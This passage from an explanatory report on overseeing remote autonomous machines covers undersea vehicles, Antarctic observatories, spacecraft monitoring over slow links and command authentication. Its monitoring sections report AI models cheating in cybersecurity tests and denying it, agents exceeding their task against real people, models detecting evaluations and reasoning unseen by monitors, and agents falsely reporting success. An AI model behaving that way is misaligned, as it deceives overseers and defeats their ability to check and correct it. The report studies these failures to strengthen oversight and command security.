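| Open water | 0.001 |
| Coastal water | 0.003 |
| Sea ice | 0.1 |
| Ice shelf | 0.7 |

In open water, several backup systems would also have to fail before the team lost the vehicle. Under an ice shelf, the expert considered a loss certain if the bug appeared, and gave a probability below 1 only because a short mission might end before the bug appeared.

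These figures are not the risk of a whole mission, which also depends on how often the fault occurs. If the bug appeared on one mission in 50, for example, it would add 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4 percent, to the risk under an ice shelf and only 0.002 percent in open water. To combine faults that have occurred on a campaign, Griffiths and Trembanis multiply the chances of surviving each one:

P(survival) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

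If each of five faults has a 0.1 chance of causing a loss, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and it rises to 99.5 percent if each fault's chance is 0.001. The method assumes that faults act independently, although a bad batch of connectors could cause several at once.

Experts can also be badly wrong about rare events, and the paper warns that they tend to choose probabilities too close to 0 or 1. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) followed up with a formal study of Autosub3 in the same four settings. Losses also vary greatly between designs. By September 2005, eight of the first ten Seagliders, an American type of glider, had been lost, but only two of the next twelve.

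A long run of successful missions is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each mission under ice carried a 2 percent risk of loss, a vehicle would still have a 45 percent chance of completing 40 missions safely. Ran's record before its loss was therefore compatible with a risk that many owners would find uncomfortable. Griffiths and Trembanis leave the acceptable level of risk to the owner, who weighs the vehicle's cost and age against their own tolerance for risk.

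### Large military vehicles

Navies are building much larger undersea vehicles for missions of weeks or months. Boeing's Orca, made for the US Navy, is about 26 meters long with its payload section. Australia has ordered a large vehicle called Ghost Shark from Anduril. Manta Ray, which Northrop Grumman built for the US military's research agency, DARPA, can anchor itself to the seabed and wait there in a low-power state.

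Vehicles on these missions stay silent partly on purpose, because transmitting can reveal their position. They can still receive messages without revealing it, so operators might be able to order a vehicle to stop but not learn whether it obeyed, the reverse of the situation with the Viking landers on Mars. A rule that brings the vehicle to the surface after a few hours without contact would defeat the purpose of staying hidden, so designers need a much longer limit or a different response.

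Vehicles with diesel generators, like the Orca, have to come up for air to recharge, which gives operators a convenient time to exchange messages with them. NATO has worked with the Portuguese Navy on using sound to send crewed submarines information, such as the positions of nearby ships, that they normally get by radio at the surface. Navies have good reason to keep the exact rules for lost contact secret, so outsiders can't judge how well people could recall one of these vehicles.

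### A winter without visitors

Dome A, the highest point on the Antarctic plateau, is an excellent site for telescopes, but equipment there is very hard to repair. Chinese expeditions stay for about three weeks each summer. For the rest of the year, the observatory has to run itself, through winter temperatures of −50 to −80 °C.

The University of New South Wales built PLATO, an automated station that went to Antarctica in January 2008, to supply instruments with power, heat and communications. It had six diesel engines, solar panels and batteries. In *PLATO control and robotics*, Luong-Van, Ashley and colleagues explain how the station handled faults in its own computers. Each of its two "supervisor" computers had a watchdog timer on a separate control board. If the timer received no signal from the computer for five minutes, it switched the computer's power off and on again. Either supervisor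 could also switch off the other if it stopped responding, though neither had needed to in the first four months.

The computer's operating system was read-only, and it kept temporary changes in memory that a restart erased. If an operator in Sydney made a change that went wrong, restarting the computer usually undid it.

The PLATO station cut its power use in steps when its batteries ran down. It first switched off the heaters. If the batteries kept draining, it sent the instruments a shutdown command and then cut their power. In the last stage, a single supervisor computer switched on from time to time. The station stopped after 204 days in its first year, but it ran continuously from January 2009 until 2012, with a servicing visit each summer, according to the University of New South Wales' *Ridge A, Antarctica*.

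The station could exchange messages with Australia throughout. Each of its Iridium modems carried 300 bytes per second, and short messages arrived in about 5 seconds even when the main connection was unreliable. By 2016, the link at Dome A could carry 128,000 bits per second, with 2,400-bit-per-second modems as a backup for commands, according to *Scientific Goals of the Kunlun Infrared Sky Survey (KISS)* (2016).

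Even the faster link is too slow for most of the data. One raw image from AST3, a set of survey telescopes at Dome A, is about 110 megabytes and would take nearly two hours to send. *Astronomy from Dome A in Antarctica* (2020) explains that the satellite plan allows only hundreds of megabytes a month before it becomes very expensive, so the raw data have to wait for the next summer's expedition.

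Operators can still see enough to keep control. *Automation of the AST3 optical sky survey from Dome A, Antarctica* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer that sends the status of every instrument to Beijing every ten minutes. If it detects a problem, it shuts down equipment where necessary and sends an emergency message, which reaches staff on duty as a text. They can then log in and take over. During some periods of trouble, staff ran the telescope manually around the clock.

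Software can work around some physical damage. In 2017, a break in a cable's shielding put diagonal stripes across the images. Astronomers removed almost all the stripes by processing the data, but the noise continued until someone repaired the cable in January 2019. When a card that received images from the camera failed, the team could switch to a second computer because they had run a fiber to both computers in advance.

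Equipment is easier to switch off than to restart. AST3's camera controllers must be warmed to at least −55 °C before they can start, so after a midwinter shutdown operators have to heat them as well as send a command. A telescope at Ridge A, 150 kilometers away, recovered from a week without power and cooled its detector back to its working temperature. *Antarctic TianMu Staring Observation Project I* (2025) described a similar arrangement for a newer telescope, which staff in Shanghai monitor, start and stop over Iridium while the stations are empty.

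### AI in the water and on the ice

Much of the adaptive behavior on these machines comes from ordinary programs. In Sprague and colleagues' design, a rule that people wrote can start a different survey in response to a sensor reading. AST3's scheduler picks the next patch of sky based on the Moon's position, the darkness of the sky and how recently the telescope looked there. The telescope's software also scores possible exploding stars and every half hour sends the best candidates to Beijing, where people decide whether to point other telescopes at them.

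Learned models may be able to do more, but there is little evidence of how they perform on real missions. *AquaWAM* (2026) presents a learned control model for underwater robots and tests it on benchmark tasks, including some in which the robot loses its measurement of speed over the seabed. A vehicle under ice depends on that measurement to find its way home. An earlier model called U0 reached its navigation goals in 87.5 percent of attempts with the sensor working and 45.6 percent without it. Its success at tracking a target fell from 70 percent to 5 percent. AquaWAM, which estimates the robot's motion when the sensor drops out, succeeded in 93.8 percent of navigation attempts and 80 percent of tracking attempts without the sensor.

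The researchers then added AquaWAM's estimator to U0, to take over whenever the sensor reported a loss. U0's navigation success rose to 96.9 percent without changing the rest of the model. Engineers could use the same approach on a working vehicle, much as they put a simple guard around a spacecraft's learned controller. But the estimator takes over only if the sensor reports its own failure. In Autosub2's trial, a faulty altimeter caused the vehicle to run into the mud.

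The benchmark also tested performance with a broken thruster. With one particular thruster dead, AquaWAM reached its destination in only 4 of 40 attempts and U0 in 1. In open water, a vehicle in that state could drop its weight and wait for a ship. Under an ice shelf, it would need to detect that it could no longer steer reliably, then either stay where it was or try to get out.

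## Monitoring through a slow and narrow link

People have to notice when a machine stays within its limits but does the wrong job, and they depend mostly on the data it sends back. Operators have traditionally collected telemetry from deep-space probes daily or several times a week. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues point out in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that engineers spend a lot of time on these data, which mostly show that the craft is working normally.

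Operators can draw on four kinds of record:

- Routine telemetry samples readings such as temperatures and voltages at regular intervals.
- An event log lists what the craft did and when, including commands it carried out and changes of mode.
- An alarm reports that a reading has left its permitted range.
- The full record stays in onboard memory until operators ask for part of it.

Engineers keep the first three small by deciding in advance what to leave out, so operators can miss things. In 1999, software on Deep Space 1 began checking the probe's sensors every second. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, reports that the software raised alarms about brief events that engineers normally missed in the slower telemetry.

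### A data budget for an AI agent

An AI agent produces far more to record than a temperature sensor. Suppose a probe has two contacts a week, one of eight hours and one of four, as Deep Space 1's operators planned for its extended mission. Suppose also that it sends data at a steady 2,000 bits per second, an assumed rate. In a week, it can send

12 × 3,600 × 2,000 = 86.4 million bits, or 10.8 megabytes

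A language-model agent on board takes one step a minute, day and night, or 10,080 steps a week. At each step it examines a 500-kilobyte image, writes about 500 words of reasoning and issues one command.

| Part of the log | Size per step | Size per week | Weeks of contact needed to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 100 bytes | 1.0 MB | 0.09 |
| Written reasoning | 3,000 bytes | 30 MB | 2.8 |
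| Images | 500,000 bytes | 5,040 MB | 467 |

The week's log comes to about 5.1 gigabytes. The whole link could carry 0.2 percent of that, but the probe also has to send science data and routine telemetry. If operators reserve a tenth of the link for the agent's log, they receive about one part in 4,700 of it. The list of commands takes up most of that share, leaving room for the reasoning behind 24 of the 10,080 steps. Compressing the text to a quarter of its size would raise that to 1,104 steps, or 11 percent, still without any images.

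Operators would therefore have a complete list of the agent's commands but few of its reasons. This is a concern because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The reasoning is the most useful part of the log, but it is also one of the hardest parts to fit through the link.

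Storing the log is easier. A year of it would take about 264 gigabytes, which modern memory can hold. Operators could then ask for the reasoning from a particular hour, but they would first have to know which hour they needed. The reasoning would take 12 minutes to send, and the 60 images from that hour would take 33 hours, or almost three weeks of contact.

### Deep Space 1's four tones

Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998, tested a way to use the link even less. Software on board assessed the probe's condition and chose one of four radio tones to show how urgently the probe needed help.

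| Tone | Meaning | What operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | Nothing |
| Interesting | Something minor happened, such as a device resetting | Make contact when convenient |
| Important | The craft could deteriorate or lose data, for instance because its memory is nearly full | Make contact within a certain time |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the craft cannot recover alone | Make contact immediately |

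In beacon monitoring, a spacecraft sends a tone that shows whether it needs contact with the ground. A ground station can detect the tone with a smaller antenna than it needs for telemetry, usually within 15 minutes. If the tone shows that contact is needed, the craft sends a summary with the most important data first. On Deep Space 1, the summary began with a list of events, followed by detailed readings from around each alarm, then periodic snapshots of all the sensors.

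The tones were especially useful for Deep Space 1 because its ion engine had to run for long periods. If the engine shut down just after a weekly contact, the probe could lose a week of thrust before anyone knew, and the mission could tolerate losing only a few weeks in total. A half-hour tone session could reveal the problem sooner and replace the four-hour midweek contact.

The team tested the tones in flight from January to April 1999. In three tests in April, the onboard software supplied the tone, and the engineer on the ground identified it without knowing it in advance. All three times, it was the tone for "interesting". The team considered the technology fully validated by July.

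However, the team never enabled the software that would have sent the urgent tone when fault protection halted the probe's work. The mission also did not rely on the onboard summaries to judge the probe's condition. The flight showed that tones could get through, but gave little evidence that the probe would send the right one in an emergency.

### When the machine judges its own condition

A tone is only as reliable as the software that selects it. On Deep Space 1, some sensors reported numbers from 0 to 255, but an error in the flight software turned values of 128 and above into negative numbers. A check for readings above 120 would have missed a true reading of 200, because the software would have recorded it as −56. The team discovered the problem when they saw impossible negative values in the data, which a tone alone would not have shown.

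The team also had trouble setting alarm limits. When the probe turned to take pictures for navigation, its temperatures and power readings moved outside their usual ranges and set off false alarms, so the team used different limits during those turns. They also tried ELMER, a program that learned the normal range of ten temperature sensors from the first four months of flight. ELMER raised three alarms during the main mission. Two were false, and the team had not explained the third. In a ground test, however, it detected a heater switching on unexpectedly without a rule for that case. The probe's fault protection kept using fixed limits, so a mistake by ELMER could not trigger a fault response.

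Silence is also hard to interpret. Sherwood and colleagues describe a proposal for SIRTF, a NASA space telescope, to send a single tone only when it needed help. Operators would listen every two hours instead of waiting up to 12 hours for a normal contact. But if they heard nothing, they could not tell whether the telescope was healthy or too damaged to transmit. Sending a regular "nominal" tone makes a missing signal more informative but uses some power.

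Self-assessment is less reliable when an AI agent does it, especially if the agent writes its own summary. An agent that has photographed the wrong coastline may report that it finished the job. Models can also give false accounts of what they did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

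Operators can rely less on the agent's account by having the spacecraft bus record the agent's commands. They can also inspect randomly chosen parts of the log. If something went wrong in 1 percent of the steps, a random sample of 24 steps would have a 21 percent chance of including at least one faulty step (1 − 0.99²⁴), and a sample of 1,104 would almost certainly include one. The reader would still have to recognize the problem.

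Monitoring can be difficult even with a fast link. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce long, dense records faster than people can properly review them. They also warn of "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve too many actions stop paying close attention. And they revive a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over. Beacon monitoring could have this effect, because a team that has received only the "nominal" tone for months has had little recent practice in reading telemetry when an urgent tone arrives.

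### Old emergencies at new delays

Even when a link can carry every reading, the readings arrive late. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) studied how this delay would affect astronauts and the people on the ground who monitor them. On the International Space Station, more than 80 experts watch the data at any moment and can intervene almost immediately.

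The NASA-led team searched transcripts and other records from Apollo and the space station for problems that the ground had to help solve quickly. They then worked out what would have happened with the round-trip delays expected on future missions, using 5 to 14 seconds for the Moon and up to 40 minutes for Mars. Apollo's delay was about 3 seconds, but NASA expects longer delays within its Deep Space Network, the antennas it uses to communicate with distant craft.

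| Round-trip delay | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Near zero | The ground commands the vehicle and can step in at once |
| About 3 seconds | The crew does the piloting |
| 5 to 10 seconds | The ground can no longer effectively oversee some crew activities |
| 1 to 5 minutes | The crew makes some urgent decisions alone |
| About 10 minutes | The crew takes over immediate operations, including responses to unexpected faults |

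Small delays matter because ground controllers often help by making quick corrections. On Apollo 16, controllers noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his partner to secure them before they caught on something. With a round-trip delay of 12 seconds, the warning might have come too late.

After the Apollo 13 accident, controllers believed that one fuel cell had only 18 minutes of power left. In that time, the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, a procedure that normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened it as they went, while answering questions from three astronauts who were each doing a different job. Parisi and colleagues think even a lunar delay of 5 to 14 seconds might have caused this exchange to break down.

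Researchers replayed the first two hours of a 2013 space station fault as if it had happened on a Mars mission. A pump in one of the station's two cooling loops had shut down, and the other loop could not cool everything. Ground controllers restarted the pump, but half an hour into the incident they realized that the loop was still too cold. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the same readings would reach Earth at minute 50, and advice could not reach the crew before minute 70. In the replay, two astronauts restart the pump while the other two sort through about 30 alarms and decide which equipment to switch off. Ground controllers do not send commands to the vehicle because they do not know its current state. On the real station, solving the problem took 12 days of round-the-clock work and a spacewalk.

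The study reconstructed these incidents on paper and did not test crews. The researchers call the effects of delays above 3 seconds "notional", and they chose incidents in which quick help from the ground mattered. The study therefore helps identify which jobs delay would disrupt, but not how often delay would cause harm. On an uncrewed craft, onboard software would have to do the crew's share of this work.

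### Review after the fact

People can still examine decisions they had no time to approve. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a 2026 Space Review opinion article on military satellites, proposes "deferred accountability". A satellite would record every decision it made while human approval was impossible, and commanders would audit the record once contact returned. Cryptography would protect the record from tampering.

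A signal takes about an eighth of a second to travel between a satellite in geosynchronous orbit and the ground, which is not the "massive light-time delay" that the article gives as one reason for the proposal. Most of the delay comes from people analyzing a threat and getting approval. The proposal makes more sense when the craft is much farther away or when jamming cuts the link, which the article also describes.

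One common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The craft calculates the fingerprint F of each new entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

Fₙ = hash(entryₙ, Fₙ₋₁)

The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. A typical fingerprint is 256 bits long and takes 0.13 seconds to send at 2,000 bits per second, while the full log stays on board. If the craft sends one every hour, operators can later retrieve an hour's entries and check that nobody has changed them since the fingerprint was sent. But they cannot tell from the chain whether the entries were true or complete when the craft wrote them, so something other than the AI should write the log.

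An audit can identify a mistake and who was responsible, lead to better software, and give operators grounds to cancel the rest of a plan or narrow the craft's delegated authority. It cannot restore spent fuel or undo a collision, so its value for preventing harm depends on how long an error takes to have an irreversible effect. The faulty software load on Mars Global Surveyor did no harm for five months, and an audit during that time could have saved the orbiter.

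*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. Investigating the incident afterwards could improve later tests but could not undo what the agents had done. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then added real-time monitoring and stricter internet controls before resuming them.

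On a craft out of contact, a real-time monitor has to run on board. It could read the agent's full log and send Earth a verdict of a few bytes. Developers on Earth often use one AI model to monitor another this way. But a second model needs computing power, and operators would again depend on an onboard program's judgment, as they did with Deep Space 1's tones. They would still need to check samples of the log themselves.

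### How much an AI's reasoning reveals

A monitor needs evidence it can interpret. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than expected.

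Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. A log of written reasoning may therefore leave out more of what led to a decision.

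OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to base models that predict text more accurately. It also found that some later training can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

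Models also often suspect that people are testing them. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in real use, though it does not show that the model would behave worse there. The weaker evidence matters for distant machines because their operators rely heavily on tests before launch. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents. A slow link most directly weakens monitoring during operation, so operators have to rely more on the other two.

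AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Its December findings also come from some of the most capable models, which need far more computing power than most spacecraft have. If OpenAI is right about base models, a smaller model on a probe would probably have to write out more of its reasoning, making it easier to monitor. Orbital data centers could run larger models, but they would usually have much faster links too.

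A written explanation is less necessary for narrow flight software. Engineers can find out why Perseverance's planner chose a schedule by rerunning it on Earth with the same activities and readings, and it can schedule only activities that operators sent. The Würzburg satellite's neural network is harder to interpret, but it takes only 39 numbers as input. Recording all of them once a second for 15 minutes, at four bytes each, would produce 140 kilobytes, which the example link could send in under ten minutes.

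To rerun a language-model agent in the same way, engineers would need the images it had seen, the part of the log that takes 467 weeks to send. They could reduce the problem by restricting the agent to, for example, a list of 50 approved commands. Each choice would then take 6 bits to record, and a week of choices would take 30 seconds to send. Engineers would still have to wait for the record of the agent's reasons, which would stay on board.

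## Proving that a command is genuine

Watching a machine does little good unless operators can act on what they see, which requires the machine to accept their commands and reject everyone else's. A spacecraft receives commands by radio, and anyone with a suitable transmitter and antenna can send it one. It can't determine who is transmitting, so it has to check from each command's contents whether the command is genuine.

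### The path of one command

Suppose an engineer wants to switch off a camera on a Mars orbiter. On a typical mission, the command goes through these steps:

1. The engineer writes the command. Colleagues review it, often with the help of a simulator.
2. Someone with the authority to do so approves it for sending.
3. Software in the control center turns it into bits and packs them into a frame, a standard block whose header names the spacecraft and the channel.
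4. A cryptographic unit adds a sequence number and a tag, a number that only a key holder can calculate.
5. Ground equipment adds a code for detecting transmission errors, and an antenna sends the frame.
6. The orbiter checks the frame for transmission errors, then checks the tag and the sequence number.
7. If everything passes, the orbiter carries out the command. Otherwise it discards the frame.
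8. The orbiter reports the result in its telemetry.

The order of the checks in step 6 helps operators find the cause of a failure. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains that a tag would also detect damage from noise, but that operators could not tell from the tag alone whether the cause was a poor radio link or an attempted intrusion. The main space agencies agree on shared communication standards through CCSDS, the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems.

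When Mars is farthest from Earth, the report in step 8 reaches the operators 44 minutes after they send the command. It shows that the orbiter accepted the command, but the operators need a reading from the camera itself to confirm that the camera is off.

### Authentication and encryption

Authentication shows that a command came from someone who holds the key and that nobody has altered the command. Encryption hides a command's contents, but someone who can't read an encrypted command may still be able to change it. CCSDS warns that encryption without authentication "can provide a false sense of security".

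CCSDS considers authentication the most valuable protection for commands, and its standard setup authenticates them without encrypting them. Someone who can forge commands could end the mission, but an eavesdropper gains little from learning that a camera is being switched off. For telemetry, the standard setup uses both authentication and encryption.

### How the check works

In the Space Data Link Security protocol, the control center and the spacecraft share a secret key. They also share a security association, a set of agreed settings that includes the key, the calculation to use and the channel it applies to. Each frame carries a 16-bit number that tells the craft which association to look up. The sender then calculates

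tag = MAC(key, header, sequence number, command)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that mixes its inputs into a number of fixed length that nobody can work out without the key. The header here means the parts of the frame's header that the association protects. The control center sends the tag and everything in the formula except the key. The craft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the two tags.

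The sequence number protects against replay, in which someone records a genuine command and sends it again later. CCSDS's draft standard *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021) gives the exact rule. The sender raises the number by one for each frame. The craft accepts a frame only if its number is higher than the last one accepted and not too far above the one expected, then stores the new number. The largest permitted gap is called the window, and operators choose it to allow for the frames they expect to lose.

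A toy version with small numbers shows why the craft needs both checks. Let the header be 3, the command "camera off" be 25 and the key be 61. To make a tag, write the header, sequence number and command side by side as one number, multiply it by the key, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The last number the craft accepted was 41, and its window is 10. The operators send "camera off" with the number 42:

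34,225 × 61 = 2,087,725, which leaves a remainder of 91

The craft gets 91 too, so it switches off the camera. The table shows what happens to that message and to four later ones, all with the same header and command.

| Message the craft receives | Tag check | Sequence check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 42, tag 91 | Craft calculates 91: pass | Higher than 41: pass | Accepted; craft stores 42 |
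| A recording of the same message | Craft calculates 91: pass | Not higher than 42: fail | Rejected |
| The recording with its number changed to 43 | Craft calculates 80: fail | Higher than 42: pass | Rejected |
| Genuine number 45, tag 58, after noise destroyed 43 and 44 | Craft calculates 58: pass | 2 above the expected 43: pass | Accepted; craft stores 45 |
| Genuine number 60, tag 87, after noise destroyed 46 to 59 | Craft calculates 87: pass | 14 above the expected 46: fail | Rejected |

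The recording has a correct tag but fails the sequence check. Changing its number gets it past that check but makes the tag wrong, because the tag depends on the number. In the last row, the craft rejects its rightful operators because they have lost more consecutive frames than the window allows. A window of 10 could have been too small for STEREO near the Sun, where operators sent thirty test commands to get one through.

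Anyone who knew the toy rule could work out the key from a single message. The real protocol's standard setup for commands uses AES-CMAC, a function based on a widely used cipher, with a 256-bit key and a 128-bit tag. An attacker who sent a thousand random guesses a second for a hundred years would have about a one in 10²⁶ chance of hitting the right tag. The sequence number has 32 bits, enough to number one command a second for 136 years.

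This protection adds 22 bytes to each frame: 2 for the association number, 4 for the sequence number and 16 for the tag. That hardly matters on most links, but the extra bytes would take 23 seconds to send on STEREO's emergency link, which runs at 7.8 bits per second. They would also more than double the length of a 20-byte command sent to an undersea vehicle by sound.

The European Space Agency (ESA) notes that increases in the counter can also reveal unauthorized messages. If the craft reports that it has accepted message number 70 when the operators have sent only 60, someone else may have the key.

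The protocol can't guarantee that a command arrives. CCSDS leaves protection against jamming, in which someone drowns out the radio signal, to other methods such as spreading the signal over many frequencies. The protocol also leaves some messages that manage the link without a tag. CCSDS accepts that risk because any disruption would be temporary and the operators can reset the link.

### Why the craft does not ask a question back

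Many systems on Earth prevent replay with a live exchange. The receiver sends a challenge, a random number it has not used before, and the sender returns a tag calculated from that number. A recorded reply fails because its tag was calculated from an earlier number.

When Mars is farthest from Earth, an ordinary command takes 22 minutes to arrive. A live exchange would take 66 minutes, because the operators' request, the craft's challenge and the tagged command would each take 22 minutes. For Voyager 1, the delay would grow from one day to three. The exchange might also outlast the contact window and have to start again.

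A craft could save one of those trips by including challenges in its routine telemetry. But the operators would still need a working downlink, and the fault they are trying to fix may have cut it. In 2023, operators corrected Voyager 2's pointing while they were unable to read its data. They could not have done so if the probe had required an answer to a challenge.

With a counter, the craft doesn't have to send anything first. CCSDS also ruled out having the two computers agree on security settings before they exchange data, as computers on Earth commonly do. It considers this too complex for space links, and often impossible because contacts are short and delays are long. It adds that the craft has limited computing power and that the control center wants to keep full authority over it. Engineers therefore fix most of the settings in advance.

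### Where the keys come from

CCSDS describes several ways to supply keys. Engineers can load all of them before launch, or load a few master keys and later send up working keys encrypted with a master key. The craft can also make its own working keys from a master key and a number sent from Earth. The number does not have to be secret. Operators need to replace working keys periodically because the risk of exposure grows with use. If the craft and the ground then use different keys, the craft rejects every genuine command.

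Because the key is shared, anything that can read the craft's copy can make valid tags. Designers of a craft that carries an AI agent therefore have good reason to keep the keys in a separate cryptographic unit that the agent can't read or change. CCSDS's design allows for such a unit and treats control of it as a vital function, one that operators may need even when the main computer isn't working.

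Proving that a command is genuine is harder when satellites command one another. If every pair in a group of 100 had its own key, the group would need 4,950 keys. CCSDS says this may become impractical as the number of pairs grows. The satellites could share one set of keys, but then a key taken from one satellite might work on all of them. The protocol also requires one satellite in each pair to be the master and the other to obey, and constellations usually have no such ranking. CCSDS suggests that larger constellations consider other approaches. An orbital data center built from many linked satellites would have to solve the same problem.

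### What NASA requires

NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (NASA-STD-1006A, 2022) requires all of the agency's programs and projects to encrypt commands along the whole path from the operations center to execution on the craft. The encryption must meet at least Level 1, the lowest level, of FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. If the main command link uses encryption, any backup link must at least use authentication.

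Read literally, the rule for the main link requires only encryption, which does not by itself prove who sent a command. NASA advises missions to use both encryption and authentication as far as possible, but does not require it. It justifies the rule partly by citing past incidents on the command links of civil missions. It also ran experiments on spacecraft at the end of their missions and found that those with neither encryption nor authentication were particularly vulnerable.

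The standard suggests several exceptions. A project that wants one must document it and get formal approval.

| Type of mission | What NASA allows |
|---|---|
| Deep space, more than 2 million km from Earth | May limit protection of the radio link if it would be a significant burden and the threat is low |
| Lower-priority missions without propulsion | May use authentication without encryption |
| Instruments carried on another organization's craft | Need to protect only the instrument's own commands, and only until they reach the host's operations center |
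| Balloons and sounding rockets | Exempt |

The deep-space exception covers the machines that are hardest for people to reach. It is still reasonable, because few organizations have an antenna that could command a probe at Mars, and a probe there that rejects its operators' commands is very hard to recover. But the exception relies on powerful antennas staying scarce. It also applies only to the radio link, so a mission that uses it depends even more on the security of its control center and ground network.

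### Craft with little or no protection

Many spacecraft fall well short of this standard. *The Satellite Encryption Gap*, from the American policy institute CSIS, reports that command links have historically been unencrypted. Before CCSDS had a shared protocol, each civil mission either invented its own protection or had none, according to *Finalizing the CCSDS Space-Data Link Layer Security Protocol* by Fischer, Aguilar-Sanchez and colleagues.

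Builders of small satellites often buy a ready-made radio module, and the rest of the craft accepts whatever commands come through it. *SatBleed* (2026), a study of such modules from several vendors, found severe weaknesses in their software, protocols and design. By comparing the findings with public telemetry, the researchers inferred that at least 28 missions in orbit carried the weak modules and were open to hostile takeover.

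Operators can't easily add authentication to a craft already in orbit. Every method CCSDS describes for supplying keys depends on secrets loaded before launch, and a cheap radio module may have nowhere to store them. Rules for new satellites are also weak. CYSAT's *NEWS*, a page on space cybersecurity, reports that the engineering association IEEE approved its first full design standard for secure satellites in March 2026, but that the standard is voluntary.

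### When the check shuts out the operators

Even good authentication works only while both ends of the link agree on the key and the counter. A fault can break that agreement, and the craft will then reject genuine commands.

CCSDS describes how this can happen. If a craft is tumbling or its transmitter is broken, its operators get no reports and have to send commands without knowing which sequence number it expects. The stored keys may become corrupted. Or the counters at the two ends may drift so far apart that every genuine number falls outside the window.

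Ordinary traffic can have a similar effect. Suppose operators send commands 43 and 44 through a service that resends anything damaged by noise, then send an urgent command, 45, through a faster service that does not. Noise damages 43, but the craft accepts 45. When the ground resends 43 and 44, their numbers are now too low, so the craft rejects both and records two genuine commands as security failures. CCSDS advises against mixing the services on one channel while commands are still waiting to be accepted.

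A command-loss timer will not necessarily solve this, because changing radios or antennas does not bring two counters back into agreement.

Spaceflight projects therefore often ask for a "clear mode", in which the craft accepts commands without a cryptographic check. CCSDS does not recommend clear mode, but accepts that it may be justified for a civilian mission that is more likely to lose its spacecraft to a broken command link than to a forged command. Operators could turn clear mode on by command, or onboard fault protection could do so automatically.

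Security guidance favors keeping authentication on in emergencies. SPARTA's *Robust Fault Management* (2022) is part of a catalog of threats to spacecraft from the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization. It tells designers to make sure that nobody can use fault protection against the craft. One of its examples is a safe mode that bypasses cryptography. Anyone who can force the craft into such a mode can also turn off the check on commands. NASA also requires authentication on backup links, even those meant for emergencies.

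CCSDS recommends a compromise called a recovery security association. The craft stores this second set of keys and settings separately, in memory that neither a power failure nor an operator's mistake can erase. Operators never use it for routine work, so its counter is unlikely to drift. If the normal association fails, they use the recovery one to send new keys, reset the counter or switch to a spare transmitter, and the craft still checks every command.

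CCSDS advises that nobody should be able to erase, reload or revoke the recovery keys, so that they are still there in an emergency. But this compromise means that operators can't cancel a key if someone steals a copy, so they have to guard the keys for as long as the craft works.

CCSDS also makes the tag too long to guess in practice, instead of blocking access after a few wrong attempts as many systems on Earth do. A bank machine can keep a card after several wrong PINs because the customer can go to the bank. On a spacecraft, the same rule could lock the operators out permanently, and an intruder could trigger it by guessing wrong.

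A recovery association is the better choice for most craft, because it deals with a lost counter or a corrupted key without letting strangers command the craft. It does not help if the unit that checks the tags breaks. The craft then needs a spare unit, and a design error could disable both. That risk is the best remaining argument for clear mode, and it is strongest for a craft that could do little harm if hijacked. NASA similarly relaxes its rule for lower-priority missions without propulsion. Clear mode is much harder to defend on a craft that can change its orbit or carries a powerful AI, which anyone could then redirect.

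### Flaws in the software

A sound protocol can still fail because of mistakes in the software that runs it. ESA, NASA and the French space agency CNES each built a version of the protocol and tested whether the versions worked together. Fischer and colleagues describe tests that sent altered tags, numbers outside the window and repeated commands, all of which the software had to detect. Such tests can miss mistakes that their designers did not think to look for.

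In 2025, the security company AISLE reported a serious flaw in CryptoLib, an open-source NASA library that implements the protocol. According to its *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*, the flaw was in the authentication code and had gone unnoticed for three years, in releases up to 1.4.1. AISLE found the flaw with an AI program and helped the developers fix it within four days. AISLE rates its severity at 7.3 out of 10.

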